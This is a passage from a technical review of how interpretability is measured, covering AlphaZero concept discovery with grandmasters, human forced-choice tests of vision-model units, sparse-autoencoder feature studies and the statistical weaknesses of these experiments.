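Program size has its own weakness, because it measures the length of the text and not its meaning. Kohler and colleagues' MountainCar program calls the car's position and velocity "s[0]" and "s[1]", and uses each three times in its calculations. Replacing these names with "position" and "velocity" would make the program 24 bytes longer but easier to read. Rounding −30.830 to −31 would make it shorter but could change what the car does. These differences hardly matter if every program in a comparison follows the same conventions, but they would if someone trained controllers to be as small as possible, since an algorithm could save bytes by using the least informative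 names.

### Tests with Ms. Pac-Man

Some researchers have begun to test game controllers on people. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes an experiment with 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. They saw situations from Ms. Pac-Man and a decision tree that imitated a controller, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. The researchers measured accuracy and response time over four trials, then asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. *ReShap* (2026) repeats this design with 50 participants.

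These experiments test simulatability much more directly than running time or program size does. But both used only one tree, which the researchers selected because it outperformed the original network and gave the clearest rules. Even perfect accuracy would show only that people could follow this tree, not that a shorter one would have been easier or that any measure ranks controllers as readers would.

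*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) evaluates controllers with similar computed measures, plus the number of leaves. In its experiments, removing some branches from the trees did not immediately reduce reward, but performance fell once the trees became too simple. The paper acknowledges that it measured interpretability only through proxies, and that user studies are needed to find out which proxies correlate with human understanding.

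Such a study would be fairly easy with Kohler and colleagues' collection, which already contains thousands of controllers for the same tasks. An experimenter could choose 20 programs of different kinds and similar length, ask people to predict each program's actions, and compare the error rates with the programs' running time and size. With 20 programs, a rank correlation of about 0.45 would be significant at the 5% level. Wang and colleagues, with six driving networks, would have needed a correlation about twice as large.

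## Chess concepts found without labels and taught to grandmasters

Chess is a good place to look for concepts that people don't have yet. Players have recorded their ideas for centuries, so researchers know roughly what people understand, and the best programs have long played better than any person. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. It combines a neural network that estimates the best move and likely result in a position with a search that uses the network to explore possible continuations. Two studies looked for concepts in the network's internal activity, one starting from concepts that players already use and the other without such a list.

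### Ideas that players already have

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) defines each concept as a function that assigns a number to any chess position. For example, one function returns 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Some functions came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose designers had written formulas for ideas such as king safety, and the researchers wrote another 116. Labelling positions this way takes far less labour than labelling photographs, because once people have defined a concept, a computer can label any number of positions.

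For each concept, the researchers trained a probe on every layer at many stages of AlphaZero's training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. Each probe predicts the concept's value from a weighted sum of the activity in one layer. Many concepts were hard to predict from the raw position or from an untrained network. Accuracy often stayed low for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose quickly. The trained network therefore carried information about many human concepts, although it had learned without human examples.

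The researchers also asked which concepts best predicted the network's evaluation of a position. The value of the pieces mattered early in training, while king safety and mobility became important later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, reviewed games played between versions of AlphaZero from four stages of training. He thought that it first improved at judging the value of pieces and then at king safety. His view is only one expert's opinion of one training run, but it agrees with the researchers' calculation, and he formed it before seeing their other results.

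Even when a probe matches a human concept well, the network's concept can differ from the human one. In some positions, the probe for Stockfish's overall score gave White a much higher score than Stockfish did. In the 12 most extreme cases, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network has to look ahead in such exchanges, whereas in Stockfish another part of the program does this.

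The researchers concluded that their concepts described only the earlier layers of the network. Accuracy typically stopped rising about halfway through the 20 main layers, and most of the patterns they found in later layers remained unexplained. As with labelled concepts in vision, a longer list would help only if somebody could think of the missing concepts.

### From two lines of play to a direction

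Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched two late layers without a list. Like TCAV, their method represents a concept as a direction in a layer's activity, but it gets its examples from AlphaZero's search instead of from a person:

1. Take two versions of AlphaZero with ratings 75 points apart, a gap at which the stronger should score about 61% against the weaker. Keep the positions where they disagree about the best move.
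2. From each position, take the line of play (a sequence of moves and replies) that the search rates highest and another that it rates lower. Ignore pairs with similar ratings.
3. Record the layer's activity after each move. Call it z<sup>+</sup> for the better line and z<sup>−</sup> for the worse one.
4. Find a direction v for which v · z<sup>+</sup> ≥ v · z<sup>−</sup> at every step, excluding the useless solution in which all the weights are zero.
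5. Of the directions that satisfy this, choose the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which tends to set most weights to zero.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers and each line lasted two steps. The better line produces (0.8, 0.3) and then (0.9, 0.6), while the worse line produces (0.2, 0.4) and then (0.3, 0.5). The direction (1, 0) satisfies the condition, because 0.8 is more than 0.2 and 0.9 is more than 0.3. The direction (0, 1) fails at the first step, because 0.3 is less than 0.4.

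The real layers have 16,384 numbers, and many directions could satisfy a few conditions by chance, so the researchers add conditions from worse lines that branch off later in the sequence. They also reverse the inequality to find plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece.

Once the program has a direction, it searches for other positions that satisfy the same conditions. Schut and colleagues call these prototypes of the concept. Each prototype is a chess puzzle, and AlphaZero's chosen move is its solution.

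### Teachability and novelty

Many of these directions apply to only one position or correspond to familiar ideas, so the researchers filter them with two measures. The first, teachability, is how much another network improves after training on the concept's prototypes. This student network is an earlier version of AlphaZero that chooses the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers train it to match the final version's move probabilities on some prototypes, test it on the rest, and compare it with a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

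Students trained on prototypes improved more on new prototypes than those trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they performed as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The second measure, novelty, compares AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters, the highest-ranked class of players. The program runs 17,184 positions from each collection through AlphaZero's network and extracts a set of basic patterns from each. It then tries to rebuild the concept's direction from the same number of patterns from either set:

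novelty = error using patterns from human games − error using patterns from AlphaZero's games

If the errors are 0.5 and 0.3, the novelty is 0.2. The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every number of patterns they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Together, the two filters would leave fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates.

Neither measure uses labelled concepts, but the novelty measure depends on moves that people chose. It therefore reflects what appears in people's games, which may differ from what they understand. A plan that every grandmaster knows but rarely has a chance to play could count as new.

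### Four grandmasters, before and after

The participants were four grandmasters who had all held world titles. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names them as Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh. Each studied three or four concepts, different from those of the other players, in three phases:

1. **Before study:** the player solved four puzzles for each concept.
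2. **Study:** the player saw the same puzzles with the continuations that AlphaZero considered best.
3. **After study:** the player solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and last phases at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer was correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's, but according to the preprint, the right move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong.

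| Player | Before study | After study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

The paper gives player 4's change as 6 points, which would be right for 7 out of 16.

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But that standard error is too small for such mixed results. If each concept's score changed by a whole number of puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.32. At that value, the gain would still be significant (p ≈ 0.02), but the evidence for it would be much weaker. Schut and colleagues describe the experiment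 as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger study.

Even so, most computed measures of interpretability lack a result this strong. Some of the world's best players did better on new puzzles after studying puzzles selected using quantities calculated without labelled concepts. Their improvement was measured by how well they solved puzzles, so it doesn't depend on whether they found the material convincing.

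### Did the players learn the concepts?

The experiment with grandmasters had no control group, although the experiment with student networks did. A control group would have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then taken the same final test. Without one, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the particular concepts and how much from practice with AlphaZero's style of play.

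Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study phase may have prompted players to look for more complex and counterintuitive moves in general. They reply that top players already do this, so the study phase should influence them less than it would weaker players. That reply is reasonable if the study phase only made players think harder, but less convincing if it also taught them AlphaZero's general habits. The researchers say that AlphaZero puts less emphasis than people do on the value of pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. A player who noticed this during the study phase could better guess any of AlphaZero's moves, including those for concepts the player had never studied.

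The student networks give some reason to suspect such a general effect. Students trained on a concept's prototypes also improved on random positions, and by more than students trained on random positions did. The networks therefore learned something useful from the prototypes beyond the concept. The players may have done the same, though Kramnik may have had less to learn about AlphaZero's style because he had already analysed its games for the 2022 study.

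The players studied different concepts, so each could also have solved puzzles from another player's concepts before and after the study phase, which would have helped to separate the explanations. If scores rose equally on studied and unstudied concepts, the players probably learned something general. A larger gain on the studied concepts would suggest that they learned those concepts in particular.

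The experiment doesn't show whether concepts with higher teachability scores are easier for people to learn. The players saw only concepts that had passed the filters, so we can't tell whether they would have learned less from concepts that failed. The paper also doesn't compare concepts' teachability scores with the players' gains. That comparison would be difficult with these data because only one player studied each concept, so a large gain could reflect an easy concept or a quick learner. An experimenter could give every player a mixture of concepts with high and low scores and see whether the scores predict which ones they learn.

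### Concepts without names

The players could explain individual plans well. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves its queen to a square where it stops a knight move, protects a pawn and prepares a pawn advance in front of White's own king. One grandmaster explained all this after seeing the solution and called the advance "not natural". Learning the concept seems to require saying what several positions have in common, which is harder than explaining a plan in one position.

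Another puzzle for the same concept shows how hard this is. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further, to attack a knight and provoke a pawn move, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn move weakens Black's king, although the detour seems to waste time. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, but the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn move.

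Schut and colleagues describe this concept as using short-term threats against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and preventive goals, a description that would fit much of grandmaster chess. They admit that the connection between the two puzzles may not be immediately clear, and that their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. They also calculated how the concept relates to ones that people had already labelled, and found links with "space" and "recapture", which help to place it but don't define it. The player who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, so people may be able to use an idea that nobody has adequately described.

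Researchers could test whether players recognise a concept without asking them to name it. Chang and colleagues tested topic models by asking participants to find the word that doesn't belong, and this would work for chess too. A player would see several puzzles from one concept and one puzzle from another, and pick out the odd one.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people will need new words for such concepts, because a familiar word encourages them to assume that a network's concept is the same as their own. They discuss a neuron in a language model that researchers called a "sentiment neuron" because its activity correlated with whether a text was positive or negative. A new word would remind readers that the neuron's concept might differ from what people mean by sentiment.

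Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that larger models may come to share human concepts anyway, but think the gap is more likely to widen once machines surpass people. AlphaZero provides a little evidence for this. As its play improved, the match between its activity and Stockfish's measure of threats first rose and then fell, and Stockfish's measure of material also became harder to predict from the later layers. Hewitt and colleagues also accept that a long description in ordinary words might do the same job as a new term, but argue that it would be too cumbersome to use, as if people had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one.

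They support the proposal with an experiment on a language model. They trained new words that could appear in its prompts and left the rest of the model unchanged. One word made the model follow limits on answer length, and another made its answers more varied. Both words communicate human concepts to a machine, which is the opposite of what the chess study attempted. A third word is closer to the chess case because it stands for the model's own concept of a good answer.

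Hewitt and colleagues also cite the chess study as evidence that people can learn machine concepts, and say the grandmasters were taught them "successfully". The study itself claims only that its results suggest this. Kim worked on both papers, so the endorsement isn't independent.

The chess study taught concepts through examples alone, so it doesn't show whether new words would help. New terms slowed down Lage and colleagues' participants, but chess players might benefit more because they could use the same word for years. Hewitt and colleagues recognise that a new word by itself only lets people refer to a concept. Players would still have to learn from examples what it meant. To test whether names help, an experimenter could give two groups of strong players the same puzzles, show only one group an invented name for each puzzle's concept, and compare how well the groups solve new puzzles.

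## Testing image-model features on people

The grandmasters showed what they had learned by solving new puzzles. Researchers can similarly test how well people understand part of an image network by asking them to predict how that part will respond to a new picture. They can then check computed scores against the results.

### Choosing between two pictures

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, introduced a forced-choice task for single units. The participant sees nine pictures that strongly activate a unit on one side of the screen and nine that activate it very weakly on the other. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each end of the unit's activation range. The participant has to choose the one that activates the unit strongly, so guessing would be correct 50% of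 the time.

The researchers tested feature visualisations, which are artificial images that a program adjusts until they activate a unit as strongly as possible. The first experiment had ten participants and used a network called GoogLeNet. Participants were right 82% of the time with feature visualisations as examples and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs. With no examples, they did little better than chance. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and lay participants.

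Two details of this study became important later. Three participants said that the weakly activating pictures had played an important part in their decisions. The researchers also admitted that participants often surprised them by choosing the right picture, and that they didn't know how the participants had done it.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the task to compare nine networks. They collected 76,000 usable answers about 767 units, with 30 people judging each unit. The networks had between 7 million and 89 million parameters, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about 1 million. People scored about 80% on every network when the examples were photographs. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

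Even 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the new pictures came from the extremes of each unit's range. For two networks, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme pictures. In the version with the least extreme pictures, the strongly activating picture still activated the unit more than about 99% of pictures do, but accuracy fell sharply, and with feature visualisations it fell almost to chance. The easiest units in the original test were not reliably the easiest in the harder ones, so a ranking of units also depends on how extreme the test pictures are.

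### Replacing the participants with a similarity score

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes a program that takes the test in place of people. The program compares each new picture with the nine strongly activating pictures and keeps the highest similarity. If that value is 0.7 for one new picture and 0.4 for the other, the program chooses the first. It can also score directions that combine several units, for which no human answers existed.

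The program runs without participants, but people's answers helped to determine what counts as similar, because the researchers compared several measures of similarity as substitutes for human judgement.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed a similar method into the Machine Interpretability Score. They report that it correlates well with the existing human results. The Brendel Group's web page about the work, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, adds that the score reproduces the ranking of networks from the 2023 experiment. The researchers also tested the score's predictions in a new experiment with people, which is better evidence than a match with answers they already had.

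This check is much more direct than the one Wang and colleagues made for robot controllers, which compared one computed measure with another. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* also describes user studies testing whether three of its measures, including clarity, agree with human perception. But a score that predicts performance on the forced-choice task can measure understanding only as well as the task does.

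A further difficulty is that the Machine Interpretability Score is meant to help optimise networks. The abstract introducing it begins with the claim that "whatever we can measure at scale, we can optimize". A network trained to score well might develop units whose strongly activating pictures merely share a background colour. The similarity program would give these units high scores, and participants might also find them easy, without learning much about how the network recognises objects.

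### Right answers from uninformative pictures

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the forced-choice task. In one example, the weakly activating pictures show corn. If one of the two new pictures also shows corn, the participant can reject it and choose the other without knowing what activates the unit.

To measure how much this matters, they replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of each unit's range, number 25,000 out of 50,000. These say almost nothing about what the unit responds to, so participants who relied on understanding it should have scored about 50%. They did better for both of the networks tested:

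| Network | Participants | Answers | Correct with uninformative examples | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62 | 2,480 | 60.0% | 58.1–62.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 46 | 1,840 | 53.6% | 51.3–55.9% |

Colin and colleagues found the flaw because they changed only one part of the explanation. Barez and colleagues define an explanation's usefulness as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. Borowski and colleagues had made that comparison and found that people without examples were close to chance. It wouldn't have revealed the flaw, because removing all the examples also removes the weakly activating pictures that let people answer by elimination.

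The choice of baseline also affects comparisons between networks. In the 2023 experiment, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses.

The flaw is real, but the reversal is less certain. If we treat every answer as independent, the approximate 95% interval for ViT-B/32's new lead of 3.4 points runs from −0.3 to 7. Subtraction is also only one way to correct for a baseline. A network with a baseline of 60% can gain at most 40 points, while one with a baseline of 53.6% can gain 46.4. As a share of the possible gain, the results are almost equal:

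- ResNet-50: (83 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 57.5%
- ViT-B/32: (80 − 53.6)/(100 − 53.6) = 56.9%

The safest conclusion is that the task can't rank these two networks. This fits the 2023 study's main finding that networks hardly differed.

Elimination can also be seen as a form of understanding, since someone who knows that a unit doesn't respond to corn can predict some of its behaviour, which would count towards simulatability. But a person with only this knowledge couldn't say what the unit contributes to the network's decisions, which is usually why researchers study it.

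### Where a feature is active and what it represents

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that don't involve choosing between pictures and applied them to six vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into patches and process the patches together. Two, ViT-S and ViT-B, had learned to classify labelled images. The other four are foundation models, meant for many uses. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone. ViT-S is smaller than the other five models, which are all about the same size.

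A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each model and tested the autoencoder's features instead. They chose 559 images from a wide range of categories. For each image, they selected the three features that contributed most to the model's classification, leaving out features that were active on more than 10% of image patches. Some features were selected for several images, so this gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model, and nearly 6,000 in all.

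Participants saw an explanation of one feature at a time. It consisted of a feature visualisation, nine strongly activating photographs, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature was active. They then did one of two tasks:

- **Where:** click on the part of a new picture where the feature should be active.
- **What:** describe the feature in a short sentence, and rate their confidence in the description from 1 to 5.

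About 440 people took part. The researchers analysed roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the practice questions and attention checks and finished in a reasonable time.

To score a click, the program finds its percentile p, the share of the new picture's heatmap with values no higher than the value at the clicked point. It compares p with m, the percentile of the heatmap's average value:

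- if p is at least m, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m);
- if p is below m, the score is 0.5 × p/m.

Suppose m is 0.7, because a small bright area raises the average above most of the heatmap's values. A click at the 85th percentile then scores 0.75, and one at the 35th scores 0.25. A click at the average scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance.

A person clicking at random would get a different score, however. With m at 0.7, random clicks fall below the average 70% of the time, with a mean score of 0.25, and above it 30% of the time, with a mean score of 0.75. Their overall mean is 0.40. When a feature's activity is concentrated in a smaller area, m tends to be higher and random clicks score lower, so the chance score still varies between models. Real participants are also unlikely to click at random. Someone who always clicked on the main object might do well without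 understanding anything about the feature. Colin and colleagues describe no group that clicked without seeing the explanation. Comparing participants with such a group would show how much the explanation helped.

A version of CLIP scored the descriptions for plausibility, which is how well a description fits the active parts of the feature's nine photographs. Descriptions paired with photographs of a different feature averaged 0.19 for plausibility. A language model that compares sentences scored the descriptions for agreement, which is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

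| Model | Where (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models of its size on the location task and on both description scores. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may succeed partly by developing features that people can't easily understand. This resembles Hewitt and colleagues' argument that machines will develop concepts people lack. Another explanation is that supervised models learn to reproduce categories that people chose, and the experiment selected features for their importance in recognising such categories. Testing features that matter for other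 uses of a foundation model might have given a different result.

The size of ViT-B's lead depends on how the heatmaps are made. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another technique, ViT-B still came first with 73.8, but DINOv3 (72.4) and CLIP (72.2) were close behind, having moved ahead of ViT-S (69.2). ViT-B's advantage over the weakest foundation models seems solid, but its lead over the best two may be small.

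The features an autoencoder finds also depend partly on its random start. The researchers trained a second autoencoder on each model from a different start. For CLIP and DINOv3, only about half of the original features had a close match in the second set, compared with 84% for DINOv2. Leaving out the unmatched features changed each model's location score by at most 3.3 points, so they don't explain the main result. But a researcher who explains one of these models through a single feature can't assume that another training run would find that feature.

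### What went with higher scores

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties of the models that correlated with the human results. One was locality, the extent to which a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the picture. They measured it with the Hoyer index, which for a heatmap of n pixels is

(√n − sum of the values / √(sum of the squared values)) / (√n − 1).

For a four-pixel heatmap, the values (1, 1, 1, 1) give an index of (2 − 4/2)/(2 − 1) = 0, and (1, 0, 0, 0) gives (2 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 1. With two active pixels, as in (1, 1, 0, 0), the index is about 0.59. It would be the same if the active pixels were in opposite corners, because the formula doesn't depend on position.

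The researchers also measured how closely each model's judgements of similarity matched people's. Coarse judgements compare very different things (is a buffalo more like a spider or like grass?). Fine judgements compare similar things, such as two species of butterfly. The table gives the correlations across the six models, with those significant at the 5% level in bold.

| Property of the model | Where | Plausibility | Agreement |
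|---|---|---|---|
| Locality | **0.91** | **0.99** | **0.82** |
| Coarse similarity (THINGS dataset) | **0.84** | **0.85** | **0.85** |
| Coarse similarity (Levels dataset) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fine similarity (NIGHTS dataset) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Fine similarity (Levels dataset) | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Relying on the same parts of a picture as people | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy at classifying images | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
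| Accuracy at outlining objects and regions | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Telling apart individual objects | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

Locality is the most relevant of these properties to the search for a measure that needs no people, because a computer can calculate it from the model's heatmaps alone, while the similarity measures need human judgements as input. Locality's correlation makes sense, since a feature that is active only on a dog's ear gives the viewer something definite to point to and name.

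All these figures are based on six models. The paper calls them Spearman correlations, but with six models and no ties, Spearman's coefficient can't fall between 0.89 and 0.94. The 0.91 is therefore probably a Pearson correlation, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.38 to 0.99. The relationship is probably positive, but we can't tell how strong it is.

The sample is also too small to establish that a relationship is absent. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to performance and that the foundation models' lower scores don't result from their greater abilities. But every correlation between interpretability and performance at classifying images or outlining objects is negative, and the interval for classification and the location task runs from −0.93 to 0.54, which includes a strong trade-off. The correlation of −0.77 between outlining objects and plausibility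 is just below, in size, the 0.81 needed for significance with six models, while the correlation of 0.82 between locality and agreement is just above it.

The paper's own figures show how easily a strong correlation can arise among six models. As a check on the method, the paper reports how accurately each autoencoder reconstructed its model's activity. Across the models, that accuracy has a correlation of about −0.94 with plausibility, stronger than any in the table except the one between locality and plausibility. Colin and colleagues reasonably point out that better reconstruction ought to make features easier to interpret, not harder. The correlation may be a coincidence, or the models may differ in some other way that affects both reconstruction and plausibility, and the same could be true of the correlation between locality and plausibility.

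Some of locality's correlations may also arise because the program computes locality from the same kind of heatmap that it uses to score clicks and to find the active parts of the photographs for plausibility. Agreement is a more independent test because it compares only people's words, and its correlation with locality was the lowest.

The 2023 experiment had already tested a related idea on single units. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel expected people to find units easier if they had a clear local peak of activity or responded to few pictures. They found no reliable relationship for either. Both studies' results can be true, because they used different tasks and measures, and Colin and colleagues compared averages for whole models. Models with more local features could have higher averages even if, within each model, the local features were no easier than the rest. Designers who want to find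 the readable features in one model need to know whether local features are easier within that model. The new data cover nearly 6,000 features, but the paper reports correlations with locality only across models.

An experiment could isolate the effect of locality by training several versions of one model that differ only in how strongly training rewards local features. The closest comparison is between DINOv3 and its predecessor, DINOv2. DINOv3's training encourages local features, and it scored 79.6 on the location task, compared with 71.0 for DINOv2, but the two models also differ in other ways.

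### Confidence without accuracy

DINOv2 came last on location and agreement and second to last on plausibility, yet participants were most confident about its features. A researcher who asked people how well they understood these models would therefore have ranked it first. Overall, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30).

In the forced-choice experiments with photographs, people's confident answers were more often right than their less confident ones for almost all of the networks. Confidence may therefore help show which of a person's answers to trust, even if it is a poor guide to which model people understand best. Feedback could also matter, since participants in the forced-choice task learned after every answer whether they were right, whereas nobody can say with certainty whether a description of a feature is right.

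*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) found a similar problem with explanations of whole decisions. Nearly 1,000 people evaluated four methods that explain image classifications by highlighting parts of the picture or matching them to typical examples. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong classifications convincing. When they saw four possible classifications of one picture, each with its explanation, they identified the correct one about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

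One of the four methods, ProtoTree, is a decision tree for recognising birds. Each question is whether the picture contains something similar to a small patch from a training photograph. The tree has 511 questions, but a single decision takes at most ten. People in pilot studies still found it overwhelming, so the researchers showed them the earlier steps and asked them to answer only the last two questions. People's judgements of which patches were similar also often differed from the model's results, so a reader can follow every branch correctly and still reach a different answer from the model's.

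### Which pictures the raters see

The choice of pictures also affects tests of written descriptions, such as the labels that Network Dissection gives to units. Researchers usually show raters the pictures that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the description fits. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this tests only recall, the share of strongly activating pictures that the description covers. If a unit responds only to lizards, "animal" does as well on this test as "lizard", because raters see only pictures that fit both descriptions and never the dogs and birds that leave the unit inactive.

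Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, which is that sets of strongly activating pictures tend to include many that only just pass the threshold, so a slightly different threshold can replace much of the set and seem to change what the feature means. They propose generating pictures instead, favouring those that activate the feature while staying as close as possible to the range of natural images. They call this closeness "interpretability", and a computer can calculate it without human input. Borowski and colleagues' results give the idea some support, since people learned more from photographs than from artificial images. But a viewer can't tell from a natural-looking picture of a lizard on a rock whether the feature responds to the lizard or the rock.

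Oikarinen and colleagues score a description over a neuron's whole range of activity by calculating the correlation between how active the neuron is on each picture and whether the description applies to that picture. To score well, a description has to fit the pictures that activate the neuron and not the others. Asking three people about every picture in their dataset would cost about $600 for one description of one neuron.

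A random sample requires less labeling but rarely contains what the description mentions. If one picture in 1,000 shows a lizard, a sample of 90 will probably contain none. The researchers therefore sample some pictures more often, mainly those that strongly activate the neuron and seem to match the description according to SigLIP. To correct for this, they give the oversampled pictures less weight. For example, a picture that is 30 times as likely to be chosen as under random sampling counts one-thirtieth as much. This method reached the same accuracy with about one-thirtieth as many labels.

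When a concept is rare, raters' mistakes can make most of the positive labels wrong. In a trial with clear concepts, raters were wrong about 13% of the time. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 pictures show a lizard. At that error rate, a rater would correctly label about nine of them "lizard" but would also give that label to about 129 pictures without one, so more than nine in ten of the "lizard" labels would be wrong.

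The researchers use Bayes' rule to allow for these errors. If 1% of pictures contain lizards and two raters both report one, the odds are

(0.87/0.13)² × (0.01/0.99) ≈ 0.45,

which corresponds to a probability of about 31%. They also tried a version that replaces the fixed 1% with SigLIP's estimate for each picture. It was more accurate in their trials, but the result is then partly a machine's judgement.

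The full study compared five methods for describing neurons, using 100 neurons from each of two networks. Two raters judged each of 90 pictures per description, at a total cost of $720. The table shows the average correlation between the descriptions and the neurons' activity, calculated from the raters' answers with the fixed 1%. It also shows the score from an earlier automated test that used SigLIP instead of people to judge the pictures.

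| Method | ResNet-50: people | ResNet-50: SigLIP | ViT-B/16: people | ViT-B/16: SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.241 | 0.151 | 0.297 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.153 | 0.067 | 0.105 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.190 | 0.123 | 0.185 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.187 | 0.077 | 0.134 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.150 |

All the correlations are low, so even the best descriptions account for little of what the neurons do. Linear Explanations, limited here to one concept per neuron, did best on both networks. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to the fact that only this method was designed to fit a neuron's whole range of activity. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA use large language models and can write much more detailed descriptions, but they focus on the pictures that activate a neuron most. They might well have done better on a test that showed raters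 only those pictures.

Oikarinen and colleagues say the order of the methods stayed stable between the automated and human tests, and conclude that SigLIP's scores are reliable. For ViT-B/16 the two orders are identical. For ResNet-50 the rank correlation is 0.7, because Describe-and-Dissect ranked second with people and fourth with SigLIP. With only five methods, only perfect agreement would be significant at the 5% level.

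SigLIP also helped to choose the pictures and combine the raters' answers, and it supplied the labels from which the winning method, Linear Explanations, learned its descriptions. The correction for oversampling should prevent the choice of pictures from favouring any method on average, and Linear Explanations still came first when the raters' answers were combined without SigLIP's estimates. Repeating the study with a different model in each role would remove the remaining doubt about whether using SigLIP favoured Linear Explanations.

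Unlike the participants in the other experiments, the raters only marked which pictures matched a phrase such as "lizard", and a program compared their marks with the neuron's activity. This tests whether a description is accurate. To test whether it also helps people understand the neuron, an experimenter could give them the description and ask them to predict which new pictures will activate the neuron.

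## Scoring language-model features with other models

A sparse autoencoder for a language model can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe and check by hand. Researchers therefore judge the features with automatically computed metrics, and use other language models to write and test descriptions of them.

### Few active features and an accurate copy

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. The autoencoder converts this list into a much longer list of feature values, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original list from them. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe the standard version, whose training minimises

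squared error of the rebuilt activity + λ × sum of the feature values.

Researchers usually report two results. Sparsity, written L0, is the average number of features active on a token. Reconstruction is how closely the rebuilt activity matches the original. One way to measure it is to put the rebuilt activity back into the language model and see how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token:

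loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with the rebuilt activity) / (loss with zeros − original loss).

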